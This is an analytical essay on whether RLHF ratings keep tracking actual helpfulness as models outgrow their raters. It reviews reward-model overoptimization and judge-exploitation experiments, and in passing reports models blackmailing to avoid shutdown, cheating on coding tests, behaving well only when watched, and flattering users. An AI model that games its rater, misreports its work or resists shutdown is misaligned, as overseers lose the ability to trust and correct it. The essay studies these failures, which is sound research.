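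According to the interview summary in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, expects better graders to keep helping for a few more generations of models. He also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that basic methods for supervising stronger models had worked better than he expected, but that much of this would start to break down with models that were "qualitatively very superhuman". Good results next year would fit both forecasts, so they should do little to change either man's mind about what comes later.

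### Who thinks the evidence is already encouraging

Leike is also one of the optimists. Early in 2025 he was worried enough about deceptive and cheating models to write an internal memo, but by January 2026 he thought the memo had aged badly. His main evidence comes from automated audits, in which one model sets up situations designed to elicit misbehavior from the model under test, such as an imminent shutdown, and another model scores the transcript. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved greatly between May and November 2025, and models from OpenAI and Google improved too. Fairly simple additions to the training data essentially eliminated one kind of misbehavior, which included blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown.

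Leike calls the audits very imperfect, and their results are not independent if one judge scores them all. Suppose there is a 30% chance, whichever account is true, that the judge cannot detect the relevant fault and passes everything. If the judge can detect it, good results have the same probabilities as before, 0.90 and 0.95. Ten good results in a row would then lower the probability of the threshold account to 43%, instead of 37%. Twenty in a row would lower it to 41%, its minimum. After a hundred in a row, it would be back at almost 50%, because the most likely explanation would by then be that the judge cannot detect the fault.

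Other kinds of measurement help because they may not share the judge's blind spots. Leike reports that fixed tests and users' impressions also showed improvement. His team also examined the models' internals to estimate how much of their good behaviour depended on recognising a test, and concluded that this played a fairly minor part. Amodei points out that AI developers use broadly the same training and alignment techniques, which may all fail in the same way, so results from a second company add less than they would if its techniques were different.

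Leike's argument also has a limited goal. He argues that developers don't have to align a superintelligence themselves if they can build a model that does alignment research as well as they do and that they have good reason to trust. They could check its work because it would be in their own field. This would postpone the hard case and leave much of the work on it to the new model. The plan depends on researchers being able to judge the research, and Leike concedes that his team had made little progress on supervising hard tasks without clear right answers, despite working on the problem for much of 2025.

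The computer scientist Boaz Barak goes further in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026). He thinks models have arguably outgrown reliable human supervision at scale, and that their alignment has kept improving anyway. He had thought progress might stall as RLHF reached its limits. He attributes the improvement partly to the lack of significant scheming or collusion among models, which lets developers use some models to monitor others, and calls this perhaps the best news in AI safety so far.

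If Barak is right, that counts against the simplest threshold account, which predicts failure when models outgrow their human raters. But he and Leike may be describing the same situation differently. Barak may mean that people no longer have time to supervise millions of transcripts, and Leike that they can still understand any one of them. There could still be a later threshold for people assisted by models.

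The way developers measure the improvement matters even more. In the table, a good result above the crossing is strong evidence because the standard does not come from the rater. If the measure is a judge's score, the threshold account also predicts high scores above the crossing, because it holds that raters approve bad work there. The probabilities might again be 0.90 and 0.95, and the result would be no stronger evidence than one from below the crossing. Barak's graphs are sketches of his intuitions, as he says in the title, so they cannot show which case applies. He does warn, however, that if models became schemers, developers would find it hard even to measure their alignment.

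In a reply to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso argued that some of the pessimists' predictions have already proved false. He said that AI did not pass through the range of human intelligence in minutes, and that systems near the human level do not always behave like ruthless optimizers. He also argued by induction that an aligned model can help people align a slightly more capable successor, which can then help with the next. In support, he cited an experiment in which non-experts working with a model did better than either could alone. Another commenter replied that this worked because the people and the model were good at different things, and that the advantage would disappear once models were better at everything.

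The failed predictions are evidence against the view that ratings will fail because AI will be a ruthless optimizer. They are much weaker evidence against the view that ratings will fail because raters make mistakes and training rewards whatever raters approve, since that view does not depend on how quickly AI improves or on whether models have a single overriding goal.

### Can a present result count against the theory?

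Critics may suspect that worries about what happens after models surpass their raters can never be tested. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this criticism of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who predict in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI trained by current methods will have alien preferences and will kill everyone once it is powerful enough. Yudkowsky and Soares support their prediction with current failures, such as blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But they give little weight to models' friendliness, because developers trained the models to sound friendly.

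Let *p* be the probability of good behavior if the worrying theory is true, and *q* its probability if the reassuring theory is true. Good behavior then has a likelihood ratio of *p*/*q*, and bad behavior has a ratio of (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). If *p* equals *q*, both ratios are 1 and neither behavior is evidence. If *p* is less than *q*, bad behavior supports the worrying theory and good behavior counts against it. Bad behavior can't support a theory unless good behavior in the same test would count against it. So anyone who says that nothing a current model does could count against their theory can't use current failures to support it.

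Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that friendly talk and cheating are different tests. Developers reward friendly talk directly, so both theories predict it, whereas nobody set out to train models to cheat or blackmail. That defence is reasonable, but Leike's colleagues removed the blackmail with a little extra training data. If the blackmail was evidence for alien preferences, its removal is some evidence against them, unless the theory's supporters had predicted that such a fix would work and would hide the problem.

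One bad result can be much stronger evidence than one good result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests if the worrying theory is true and in 0.1% if it is false. One failure multiplies the odds on the worrying theory by ten, while one success multiplies them by 0.991, so it takes about 250 successes to cancel out one failure. Someone who is alarmed by one bad result and barely reassured by one good result may be reasoning correctly. But a hundred independent successes would still lower the probability of the worrying theory from 50% to 29%, so its supporters cannot ignore good results indefinitely.

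*Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by a researcher at OpenAI, argues that models are becoming so aware of their circumstances that they will behave well whenever people might be watching. We may already have reached the highest level of capability at which good behavior is trustworthy evidence. The researcher treats recent attacks by groups of AI agents as strong evidence of danger, which is consistent if good behavior by those agents would have been reassuring. But under this argument, future good behavior could hardly change the researcher's mind, so the theory needs another kind of test. Hubinger suggests reading a model's internal activity, which might reveal what its behavior conceals. A more capable model may be better at acting aligned during a test, but it isn't clearly better at not thinking about the fact that it is acting.

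Barnett and colleagues' explanation has a similar weakness. They argue that current failures reflect human drives rather than alien ones, since people also flatter, cheat and blackmail. But people do almost everything, good and bad, so models' good behavior can't support a theory of human drives until the theory rules out something models might do.

### What each side has to commit to in advance

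When a model passes the expected threshold without trouble, supporters of the threshold account can protect it from refutation by saying that the true threshold must be a little higher. This is legitimate if they also become less confident in the account each time. Suppose someone thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie at any of ten levels of capability, and that results are always good below it and always bad above it. If models pass five of the levels safely, half of the possible thresholds are ruled out, and an initial confidence of 50% in the account should fall to 33%. After nine levels it should fall to 9%. If that person never says where the ten levels are, they can hold the account indefinitely without becoming less confident in it, however many good results come in.

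This kind of test needs models at intermediate levels of capability. Yudkowsky and Soares write of a gap between "before" and "after", with one chance to get across. Barnett and colleagues reply that there are many intermediate degrees of power, and compare AI to Microsoft, which nobody can easily switch off but which cannot take over the world. In the comments on his post, Hubinger worried that the gaps between successive models would keep growing, because AI capabilities grow exponentially. A critic who had worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many tests, replied that this depended on the units. Capability had been rising in a straight line on that index. The length of tasks that models can complete grows exponentially, but its logarithm also rises in a straight line. Neither scale measures how well models mislead raters, so this dispute does not show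 how much warning developers will get.

For ratings, a useful commitment has to name the task, the rater and the tools the rater may use. It also has to give a measure of actual helpfulness, a range in which the threshold should lie, and the probability of a good result on each side of the threshold. Without those probabilities, a supporter who sees a good result can always say that they half expected it.

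People who believe the improvement is genuine should provide the same, including a statement of how much divergence would be too much. Garriga-Alonso came closest to stating this when he listed, in a further comment, developments that would be bad news for his view. The values of successive models might drift apart, or models that seemed aligned might produce false safety research without any sign of it in their reasoning. He also predicted that developers could, to a significant extent, train models against readings of their internal activity without teaching them to hide it. He wrote that he would be less confident if this prediction failed, but that his view did not depend on it.

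## How helpfulness can rise while the gap widens

A prediction about divergence has to specify which gap it concerns. There are at least three, and one can widen while another narrows.

Let *R* be a model's rated helpfulness and *H* its actual helpfulness on the same scale. Let *P* be the actual helpfulness that the same starting model would reach if its developers trained it on perfect ratings.

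- The absolute gap is *R* − *H*. Divergence is growth in this difference.
- The relative gap is (*R* − *H*)/*R*, the share of the rating that actual helpfulness does not back up.
- The achieved share is *H*/*P*. The further it falls below 100%, the more help the rater's errors have cost.

The table gives invented scores for two versions of a tax assistant.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
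| Rated helpfulness, *R* | 60 | 80 |
| Actual helpfulness, *H* | 50 | 60 |
| Actual helpfulness with perfect ratings, *P* | 55 | 80 |
| Absolute gap | 10 | 20 |
| Relative gap | 17% | 25% |
| Achieved share | 91% | 75% |

The new version is worse on all three measures, yet anyone who switches to it gets better advice.

The measures don't have to move together. If the new version had a rating of 75 and an actual helpfulness of 63, the absolute gap would have grown from 10 points to 12 while the relative gap fell from 17% to 16%. The achieved share can be low even when rated and actual helpfulness are equal. Suppose 70% of answers are right, and a rater approves 70% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. The approval rate then equals the share of right answers, so there is no gap. But this rater is at the evaluation crossing, so a model trained on the approvals would learn nothing about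 which answers are right.

Measuring the achieved share takes a second training run with perfect ratings, which is possible only where exact answers exist. (On mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues found a peak accuracy of 73% with a judge's votes and 77% with true answers.) There is also a theoretical reason to expect this share to fall as models improve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a developer who has *M* comparisons between answers whose quality varies with standard deviation σ. In their simplified model, no way of using those comparisons can raise average quality by more than

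σ√(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *K* measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting point, and *p* is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given request. If *p* is ½, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, from 6.9 to 13.8, which raises the ceiling by only 41%. If *K* rose from 6.9 to 27.6 in the same period, perfect ratings would have allowed the gain to double. A developer who reached the ceiling both times would have a policy whose gain was 41% larger, but only 71% of what perfect ratings could have delivered.

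### A reward model in the role of truth

The best-known measurements of how rated and actual quality diverge come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI. Collecting enough ratings from people was too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers, or trained a model to give answers, that the proxy scored highly, and used the gold model only to measure the result. The proxy's score therefore corresponds to rated helpfulness and the gold model's score to actual helpfulness.

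They pursued the proxy's scores in two ways. In best-of-*n* selection, the policy writes *n* answers to a question and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy itself. For both, *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the resulting distribution of answers differs from the original one. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed

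- *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* selection
- *d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning

with different values of α and β for each method. In the best-of-*n* formula, α is the quality that each unit of distance adds at first, and β determines how quickly that return shrinks. The researchers chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it successfully at up to 60,000 answers per question.

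To see what the best-of-*n* formula implies, let α be 1 and β be 0.1, and suppose for simplicity that the rating equals *d*. The real proxy scores rose roughly in proportion to *d*, but a straight line fitted them poorly.

| *d*, which is also the rating | Actual quality | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 40% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 6 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 60% |

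Actual quality rises until *d* reaches 5, and both gaps grow throughout that rise. If perfect ratings would have raised quality to *d*, the share of that quality actually achieved falls from 80% at *d* = 2 to 50% at *d* = 5. A developer who measured only actual quality up to *d* = 4 would see it rise at every step. Those measurements would fit both the genuine-improvement account and a decline that was about to begin.

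The relative gap of 50% at the peak does not depend on β. Quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where it equals α*d*/2, which is half the rating when α is 1. A proxy with a smaller β gives a later and higher peak, but the relative gap there is the same.

The gain in actual quality from each further unit of rating gives an earlier warning. In this example, the gain is 1 − 0.2*d*, which is 0.6 at *d* = 2, 0.2 at *d* = 4 and zero at *d* = 5. Between *d* = 4 and *d* = 5, the rating rises by one point and quality by 0.1 points.

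Most of the table lies outside the range that Gao and colleagues tested. The KL divergence for best-of-*n* is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so reaching *d* = 2 takes about 150 answers per question and reaching *d* = 4 takes about 24 million. Their largest test reached a *d* of about 3.2. But smaller proxies had larger values of β, so their gold scores peaked at a smaller *d*, and Gao and colleagues did observe gold scores rising and then falling.

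The result is similar for reinforcement learning. With α at 1 and the rating again equal to *d*, the relative gap is β ln *d*, which grows both before and after the peak. The formula can't hold near *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite. Direct methods, which train on preferences without a separate reward model, follow the same curve, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

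The gold model is an imperfect rater too. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the proxy's top-scoring one was "A sponge", which is correct. The proxy scored it at 0.23 and the gold model at 0.48. Out of 100, the top answer was a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was about a pothole, and the gold model scored that at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, so the full gap between ratings and truth could be larger than the one they measured.

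### What happened with larger policies

Gao and colleagues also compared a policy of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion. The larger policy did not exploit the reward model sooner, although one might expect it to. It started with better answers and gained less from optimization against the proxy. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both.

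Gao and colleagues got similar results with a proxy of 12 million parameters and one of 3 billion. The 3-billion-parameter proxy was larger than one policy and smaller than the other, and the larger policy did not exploit it noticeably more. This is weak evidence against the threshold and gradual-gap accounts, because two sizes can't reveal the shape of a curve and parameter count is a crude measure of whether a policy is more competent than its rater. Gao and colleagues also thought that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model actively, and warned that their trends might break down once models could do so. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used four sizes of policy and one type of judge, and found that the largest policy reached the highest peak but began to decline earliest.

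Whether larger policies do worse can also depend on which gap is measured. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer medical questions. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, checked each answer against a list of criteria and gave credit for those it judged the answer to have met. A panel of three stronger models checked the same answers but played no part in training. At each checkpoint, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria newly credited by the judge were rejected by all three panel members. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, that share rose from 39% to 65% during training, while the panel's overall score rose and then leveled off.

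Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger policies, of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. All three sizes, including the original, ended with similar ratings from the judge, and the panel scored the larger policies' medical answers higher, so the absolute gap was smaller for them. Yet the undeserved share of new credit rose by about 25 percentage points at every size, which means the judge's latest approvals were becoming less trustworthy even for the policies that gave better answers.

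### Why the gap is hard to read

A reward model learns from comparisons, which give information only about differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score would not change which answer wins, so the zero point is arbitrary. Gao and colleagues therefore shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, standardized the spread of the gold scores, and rescaled the proxies to fit the gold model's preferences.

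Unless ratings and actual quality are measured on a common scale, the absolute and relative gaps between them can take almost any value. At *d* = 4 in the example, the rating is 4 and actual quality is 2.4. If the rater used units half as large, the rating would be 8 and the relative gap would be 70% instead of 40%. If the units were twice as large, the rating would be 2 and the absolute gap would be negative. The choice of units doesn't affect where actual quality peaks.

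Approval rates avoid this problem, since approved answers and right answers are both shares of the same total. But an approval rate can't exceed 100%, so the absolute gap between approval and accuracy has to shrink as a policy approaches perfect accuracy, even if the rater approves everything.

This ceiling weakens some of the evidence for the genuine-improvement account. In *SpecBench*, the coding agents' scores on the visible tests were already close to the maximum, so any improvement on the held-out tests had to reduce the difference between the two scores. The smaller difference shows that stronger agents wrote better software, but it is poor evidence that they were less likely to exploit a flaw in the visible tests when they found one. Similarly, once nearly every answer gets a 10 on a 1-to-10 scale, the average rating can't reflect further exploitation or improvement.

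Elo ratings have no such ceiling, but they compare models only with one another. Suppose voters put one model 100 points ahead of another, but experts with time to check the answers would split evenly between the two. The 100-point lead then comes from something other than quality. If both models flatter voters equally, neither gains an advantage, so the ratings don't reveal the flattery. A developer also can't subtract one evaluator's Elo ratings from another's. Raychev and colleagues explain that each set depends on its evaluator, the models compared, the fixed point of the scale and the schedule of matches.

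In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes a case from April 2025. Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model with an Elo rating of 1417, the second highest on Chatbot Arena. The model on the leaderboard was an experimental variant tuned for Arena's voters, and it gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The version Meta released ranked far lower when it was added later. The votes showed that people liked the variant's answers, but not whether those answers were more useful.

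Testing a policy on new questions doesn't reveal the gap either. Such a test can detect memorization, because a model that has only memorized its training examples does worse on new ones. But a policy that exploits its rater can get high ratings on new questions too, because, as Lambert points out, the fault is in what the score measures.

### Joint decline and disagreement between judges

Some training failures do not widen the gap. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) distinguished several kinds of failure by following small models, about the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, through training. The study compared each model's answers to the same requests at successive checkpoints and recorded whether the reward model's score rose or fell. Two outside judges, a Claude model and an OpenAI model, also scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 10. The table uses the Claude judge's scores to measure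 quality.

| Reward model's score | Claude judge's score | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Fell | 127 |
| Rose | Rose | 100 |
| Fell | Fell | 99 |
| Fell | Rose | 122 |
| One score changed and the other did not | | 724 |
| Neither score changed | | 748 |

One request was for advice on tax software. An early answer mentioned the real products H&R Block and TurboTax, while a later one recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The reward model's score rose, but the Claude judge's score fell from 6 to 2 and the OpenAI judge's from 7 to 4. More training on that reward model could make such answers worse while their rating kept rising.

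When rated and actual helpfulness both fall, the decline is easier to notice because the rating drops. The gap between them may not change, though. If the rating drops from 8 to 6 and actual helpfulness from 7 to 5, the difference is still one point, so a stable gap doesn't guarantee that training is helping.

The two judges moved in opposite directions in 75 of the 1,920 cases. On one request for a private address, the Claude judge's score fell from 5.5 to 2 between checkpoints, while the OpenAI judge's rose from 1 to 3. Such a change can widen the gap by one judge's standard and narrow it by the other's, so someone has to decide what a good answer is before measuring the gap. Judges' instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. In one of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiments with a strong training judge, the three panel models preferred the trained policy's answers on 86%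 of requests when they used the list of criteria. Without the list, they preferred the original model's answers on 78%.

In the 448 cases where the reward model's score and the Claude judge's score both changed, they moved in the same direction only 199 times, or 44%, slightly less often than the 50% expected by chance. But Abahana collected only one score per answer from each judge, and neither judge is a reliable measure of true quality, so some of the changes may be noise. When the study ignored changes smaller than 0.2 points, the number of cases in which the rating rose while quality fell dropped from 127 to 86.

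In 3 of the 12 training settings, ratings rose as quality fell on individual requests, but the average scores never showed this. The study's categories also miss the pattern in the best-of-*n* example, because they record only the direction of each change. Moving from *d* = 2 to *d* = 4 raises both rating and quality, which Abahana would classify as "stable alignment" even though the relative gap doubles.

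### Whether users should mind

While the assistant keeps getting better, the widening gap doesn't matter to someone who would use it anyway, checks its answers as carefully as before and can live with its mistakes. People benefit from actual helpfulness, and in the example they are better off at *d* = 4 than at *d* = 2. A person who asks for dinner recipes, for instance, loses nothing if a rater overrates the recipes.

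The objection fails when people use ratings to decide whose advice to take. Suppose an accountant's advice is actually worth 3 and is rated 3. At *d* = 2, the assistant is rated 2, so a client who goes by ratings hires the accountant and gets advice worth 3. At *d* = 5, the assistant is rated 5, so the client switches to it and gets advice worth 2.5. The client now gets worse advice, even though the assistant's advice has improved by more than half since *d* = 2.

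A more accurate assistant can also lead people to accept more mistakes. Suppose its share of right answers rises from 70% to 80%, while the share of wrong answers that users accept doubles from 40% to 80%. In every 100 answers, users get ten more right ones but accept 16 wrong ones instead of 12. If they accept all the right answers, they benefit overall only if accepting a wrong answer does less than two and a half times as much harm as a right one does good. That is probably true of film recommendations, where a mistake wastes an evening, but unlikely to be true of drug doses.

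Users may be satisfied with an assistant that could have been better. At *d* = 5 in the example, they get half of what perfect ratings could have delivered, but they never see the better assistant. A developer deciding whether to pay for more careful raters should therefore consider the achieved share even when no users complain.

The objection also assumes that help will keep growing, but ratings may not show when it stops. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with a weak judge, the judge's score was highest at or near the end of training. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with that judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The researchers found a way to detect the peak without outside judges. They had the policy write answers with the list of criteria in its prompt, then calculated how much less likely it would have been to write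 them without the list. That difference stopped shrinking at about the time quality peaked. This could help developers stop training in time, but only if they haven't already taken the rising ratings as proof that nothing is wrong.

Users' satisfaction can't establish that a gap is harmless, because satisfaction is itself a rating. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. As Lambert recounts, users in a trial preferred the new version and it did well on the usual benchmarks, but expert testers reported that something felt off. The model endorsed almost anything, including one user's feeling of being both "god" and a "prophet". OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. It had not run a test for excessive agreement, whose results could have outweighed the favorable ratings.

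## Experiments in which a model outgrows the model that judges it

Part of the case for a threshold comes from experiments in 2022 by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who trained software agents on rewards that did not quite match what the designers wanted. They varied the agents' capability by changing the size of their networks, how finely they could control their actions, how clearly they could observe their surroundings and how long they trained. The more capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In some cases, agents above a certain level of capability behaved differently, and their true reward fell sharply.

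Those agents had no rater to overtake, because fixed formulas supplied their rewards. Imagine a cleaning robot that earns a point for every gram of dust it picks up. While its arm is too short to reach its own dustbin, it can score only by cleaning. With a slightly longer arm, it can tip the dust out and collect it again. The threshold lies where the exploit comes within the robot's reach, which has nothing to do with how clever the person who chose the reward was. Sudden failures of this kind make a threshold plausible, but they don't place it at the rater's level. (Gao and colleagues, who used a learned reward model, found that a policy's size made little difference.)

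To find the point at which a policy surpasses its rater, an experimenter needs a rater that can attempt the same task as the policy. If the rater is a language model, the experimenter can give both models the same test and train the policy until it scores higher than the rater.

### A policy that passes its judge during training

Kenton and colleagues ran such an experiment with two Google models. The policy was a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged throughout. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge read each question and the policy's solution, without an answer key. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The policy started just below that level and soon passed it.

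The researchers followed three quantities on held-out problems: the policy's reward, its share of correct answers, and how well the judge's verdicts matched the answer key. They measured the match with the Matthews correlation coefficient. In the notation introduced earlier, with *P* for the share of answers that the judge approves, this coefficient equals

(1 − *f* − *g*) × √(*a*(1 − *a*) / (*P*(1 − *P*))).

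It is 1 when every verdict is right, and it falls to 0 at the evaluation crossing.

With the judge alone, the policy's reward kept rising while the judge's coefficient fell steadily. The policy's accuracy rose, then declined.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | What happened afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward rose |
| Judge assisted by a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
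| Known answers | 77.3% | Accuracy leveled off |

The policy also served as the critic. In that role it read a solution and argued that it was wrong, and the judge read the argument before voting. The solver and critic split a fixed amount of reward, so one gained whatever the other lost. This setup, called debate, kept the judge's coefficient stable for much longer. It also recovered about 45% of the 4.7-point accuracy gap between training on the judge's votes and training on known answers.

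These peaks come from three runs with the judge alone, four with debate and only one with known answers, so the last figure could easily shift slightly with more runs. What happened after the peak matters more, because a developer would need an answer key to know when to stop training, and a developer who had one would hardly need a judge. Without the key, a developer would see only the reward rising.

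By the time training with the judge alone was 30% complete, about 90% of solutions contained non-mathematical commentary that served to influence the verdict. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge itself had not changed, so how carefully it assessed solutions depended partly on what the policy wrote.

### Whether the decline began at the overtaking

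Training on the judge's votes kept improving the policy's accuracy for almost six points after it drew level with the judge at about 66.7%, where a simple threshold account would predict trouble. This is good evidence that ratings can stay useful after a policy overtakes its judge at generating answers, at least while its lead is small.

The judge's coefficient started falling before accuracy peaked, and the researchers describe the fall as steady. A steady fall fits the gradual-gap account better than a sudden fall would, but the coefficient also depends on the policy's accuracy. For example, if a judge consistently accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, the coefficient drops from 0.53 to 0.52 as the policy's accuracy rises from 66.7% to 72.6%, even though the judge is as reliable as before. That effect is too small to explain a long decline, but it could account for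 a slight dip around the point where the policy overtakes the judge.

The experiment can't show where the decline began. Kenton and colleagues report only that the policy surpassed the judge quickly, which leaves almost no training below the judge's level to compare with the rest. Each further training step also gave the policy more mathematical skill and more practice at winning approval, so the policy might have kept getting better at persuading the judge even if its mathematics had stopped improving.

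One variation provides something like the missing stretch. The researchers instructed the policy to give wrong answers, which put its accuracy far below its normal starting point. Training on the judge's votes overcame the instruction, and accuracy climbed to about the same peak as usual. With a weakened judge, the policy still improved before it exploited the judge, and it did so more slowly than a policy without the instruction. The researchers think the policy spent about the first 20% of training learning to disregard the instruction, and only then learned mainly to exploit the judge.

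The genuine-improvement account seems to hold here at first and then fail. Training favored honest work while it offered easy gains. But the policy could already solve many of the problems before it learned to ignore the instruction, so training stopped favoring honest work when those gains ran out. When that happens depends on what the policy has left to learn, and not necessarily on the judge's ability. In the main experiment, too, a policy at 72.6% was approaching the 77.3% it could reach even with known answers, so the decline might have begun at the same place if the judge had been somewhat better or worse at mathematics.

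Another result suggests why real gains in mathematical skill run out before gains from exploiting the judge. When the researchers cut the number of training problems by 80%, the policy trained on known answers did well on the problems it had seen but noticeably worse on new ones. Skill at getting high scores from the judge carried over to new problems more easily. Their explanation is that a judge may make the same mistake on every question, while the mathematical skill needed differs from one question to the next. If so, a shortage of varied problems favors exploitation, whichever of the two models is more capable.

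### Weakening the judge

Kenton and colleagues also deliberately weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning before the verdict and limiting its visible reply to fewer than 50 words, so it was unlikely to be able to solve the problems. The policy exploited the weakened judge faster.

Three of the four accounts predict that result, so it is weak evidence for any one of them. The threshold account explains it by the policy being past the threshold from the start, the gradual-gap account by a larger gap, and the rater-skill account by a worse judge.

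The researchers also helped the weakened judge by adding a third turn to the debate, in which the solver answered the critic. The judge's coefficient then declined at about the same rate as the normal judge's did in a two-turn debate, though from a lower starting point, and the policy became nearly as accurate as it did with the normal judge. The researchers conclude that the rate at which a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the rater-skill account, in which the damage depends on the judge's initial accuracy.

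The critic did not help reliably. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers capped its arguments at 50 to 150 words. With the weakened judge, critics often invented errors. The policy also exploited the judge faster when the judge chose between two solutions than when it assessed one. This is a concern for developers who collect ratings as comparisons, as RLHF usually does.

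### Exploitation by policies that are worse than their judges

Wang's twelve combinations of policy and judge, which an earlier section used to compare the gap with the judge's skill, show that a policy can exploit a judge even when the judge is clearly more capable. The two policies had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and initially solved 33% and 61% of held-out school mathematics problems. Most of the judges were larger, with up to 8 billion parameters.

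Wang measured exploitation by how far the false approval rate had moved from its starting value *f*₀ towards 100%:

*h* = (*f* − *f*₀) / (1 − *f*₀).

A judge that accepted 16% of wrong answers at the start and 47% later would have an *h* of about 0.37. The table covers the Qwen-family judges and gives each one's AUC, as defined earlier, measured before training.

| Judge's parameters | Policy's parameters | Judge's AUC | Steps until *h* reached 0.3 | *h* in steps 101–150 |
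|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.74 | 14 | 0.98 |
| 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.68 | 17 | 0.97 |
| 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.84 | 17 | 0.82 |
| 3 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 23 | 0.65 |
| 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.89 | 49 | 0.37 |
| 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.87 | 45 | 0.41 |
| 0.6 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.70 | 18 | 0.98 |

Replacing the policy changes these results much less than replacing the judge. Under the 7-billion-parameter judge, moving to the stronger policy cuts the judge's lead on Wang's scale from 2.75 to 1.49, yet *h* ends up at nearly the same level. Across all twelve combinations, the depth of exploitation has a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and of −0.30 with the judge's lead (−0.80 to 0.34). The intervals overlap too much to tell which of the two is more strongly correlated with the depth of exploitation.

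The case that the judge's own skill matters rests more on Wang's comparison, described earlier, in which exploitation came 3.5 times sooner for the judge with the larger lead. That ratio is based on the number of steps until *h* reached 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.3, it drops to 2.6. The cutoff can also change a conclusion about policy size. Under the 7-billion-parameter judge, both policies reached 0.3 at about the same time, but the larger one reached 0.5 in about 90 steps and the smaller in about 190. Wang puts less weight on the higher cutoff because *h* settled just below it for that judge.

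The wrong answers that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted contained ordinary mistakes. For example, in one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41.

A more extreme case occurred under the 1.5-billion-parameter judge. By step 150, the smaller policy's accuracy on held-out problems had fallen from 33% to 9%, and the judge approved nearly everything the policy wrote. This judge could solve 60.5% of the problems itself. Training had therefore brought the policy to the evaluation crossing while it was still far worse at the task than the judge and nowhere near the generation crossing.

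### Why a capable judge accepts bad work

A judge that can solve a problem may still approve wrong answers if it doesn't use that ability when judging. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) used one 4-billion-parameter model both to write answers to school mathematics problems and to judge them. The model had to write its answers in a format that left no room for reasoning, which held its accuracy to about 20%. Training it on its own verdicts raised the approval rate from 72% to 94% but did not change its accuracy. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the approval rate did not inflate and accuracy rose by about three percentage points, so the inflation came from the judge's verdicts and not from the training method.

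The judge could solve about 93% of the problems that the writer had got wrong, but when told to work out each problem and compare answers, it still approved 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the writer's, it approved 1.2%. Seeing a plausible answer evidently made the judge more likely to accept it.

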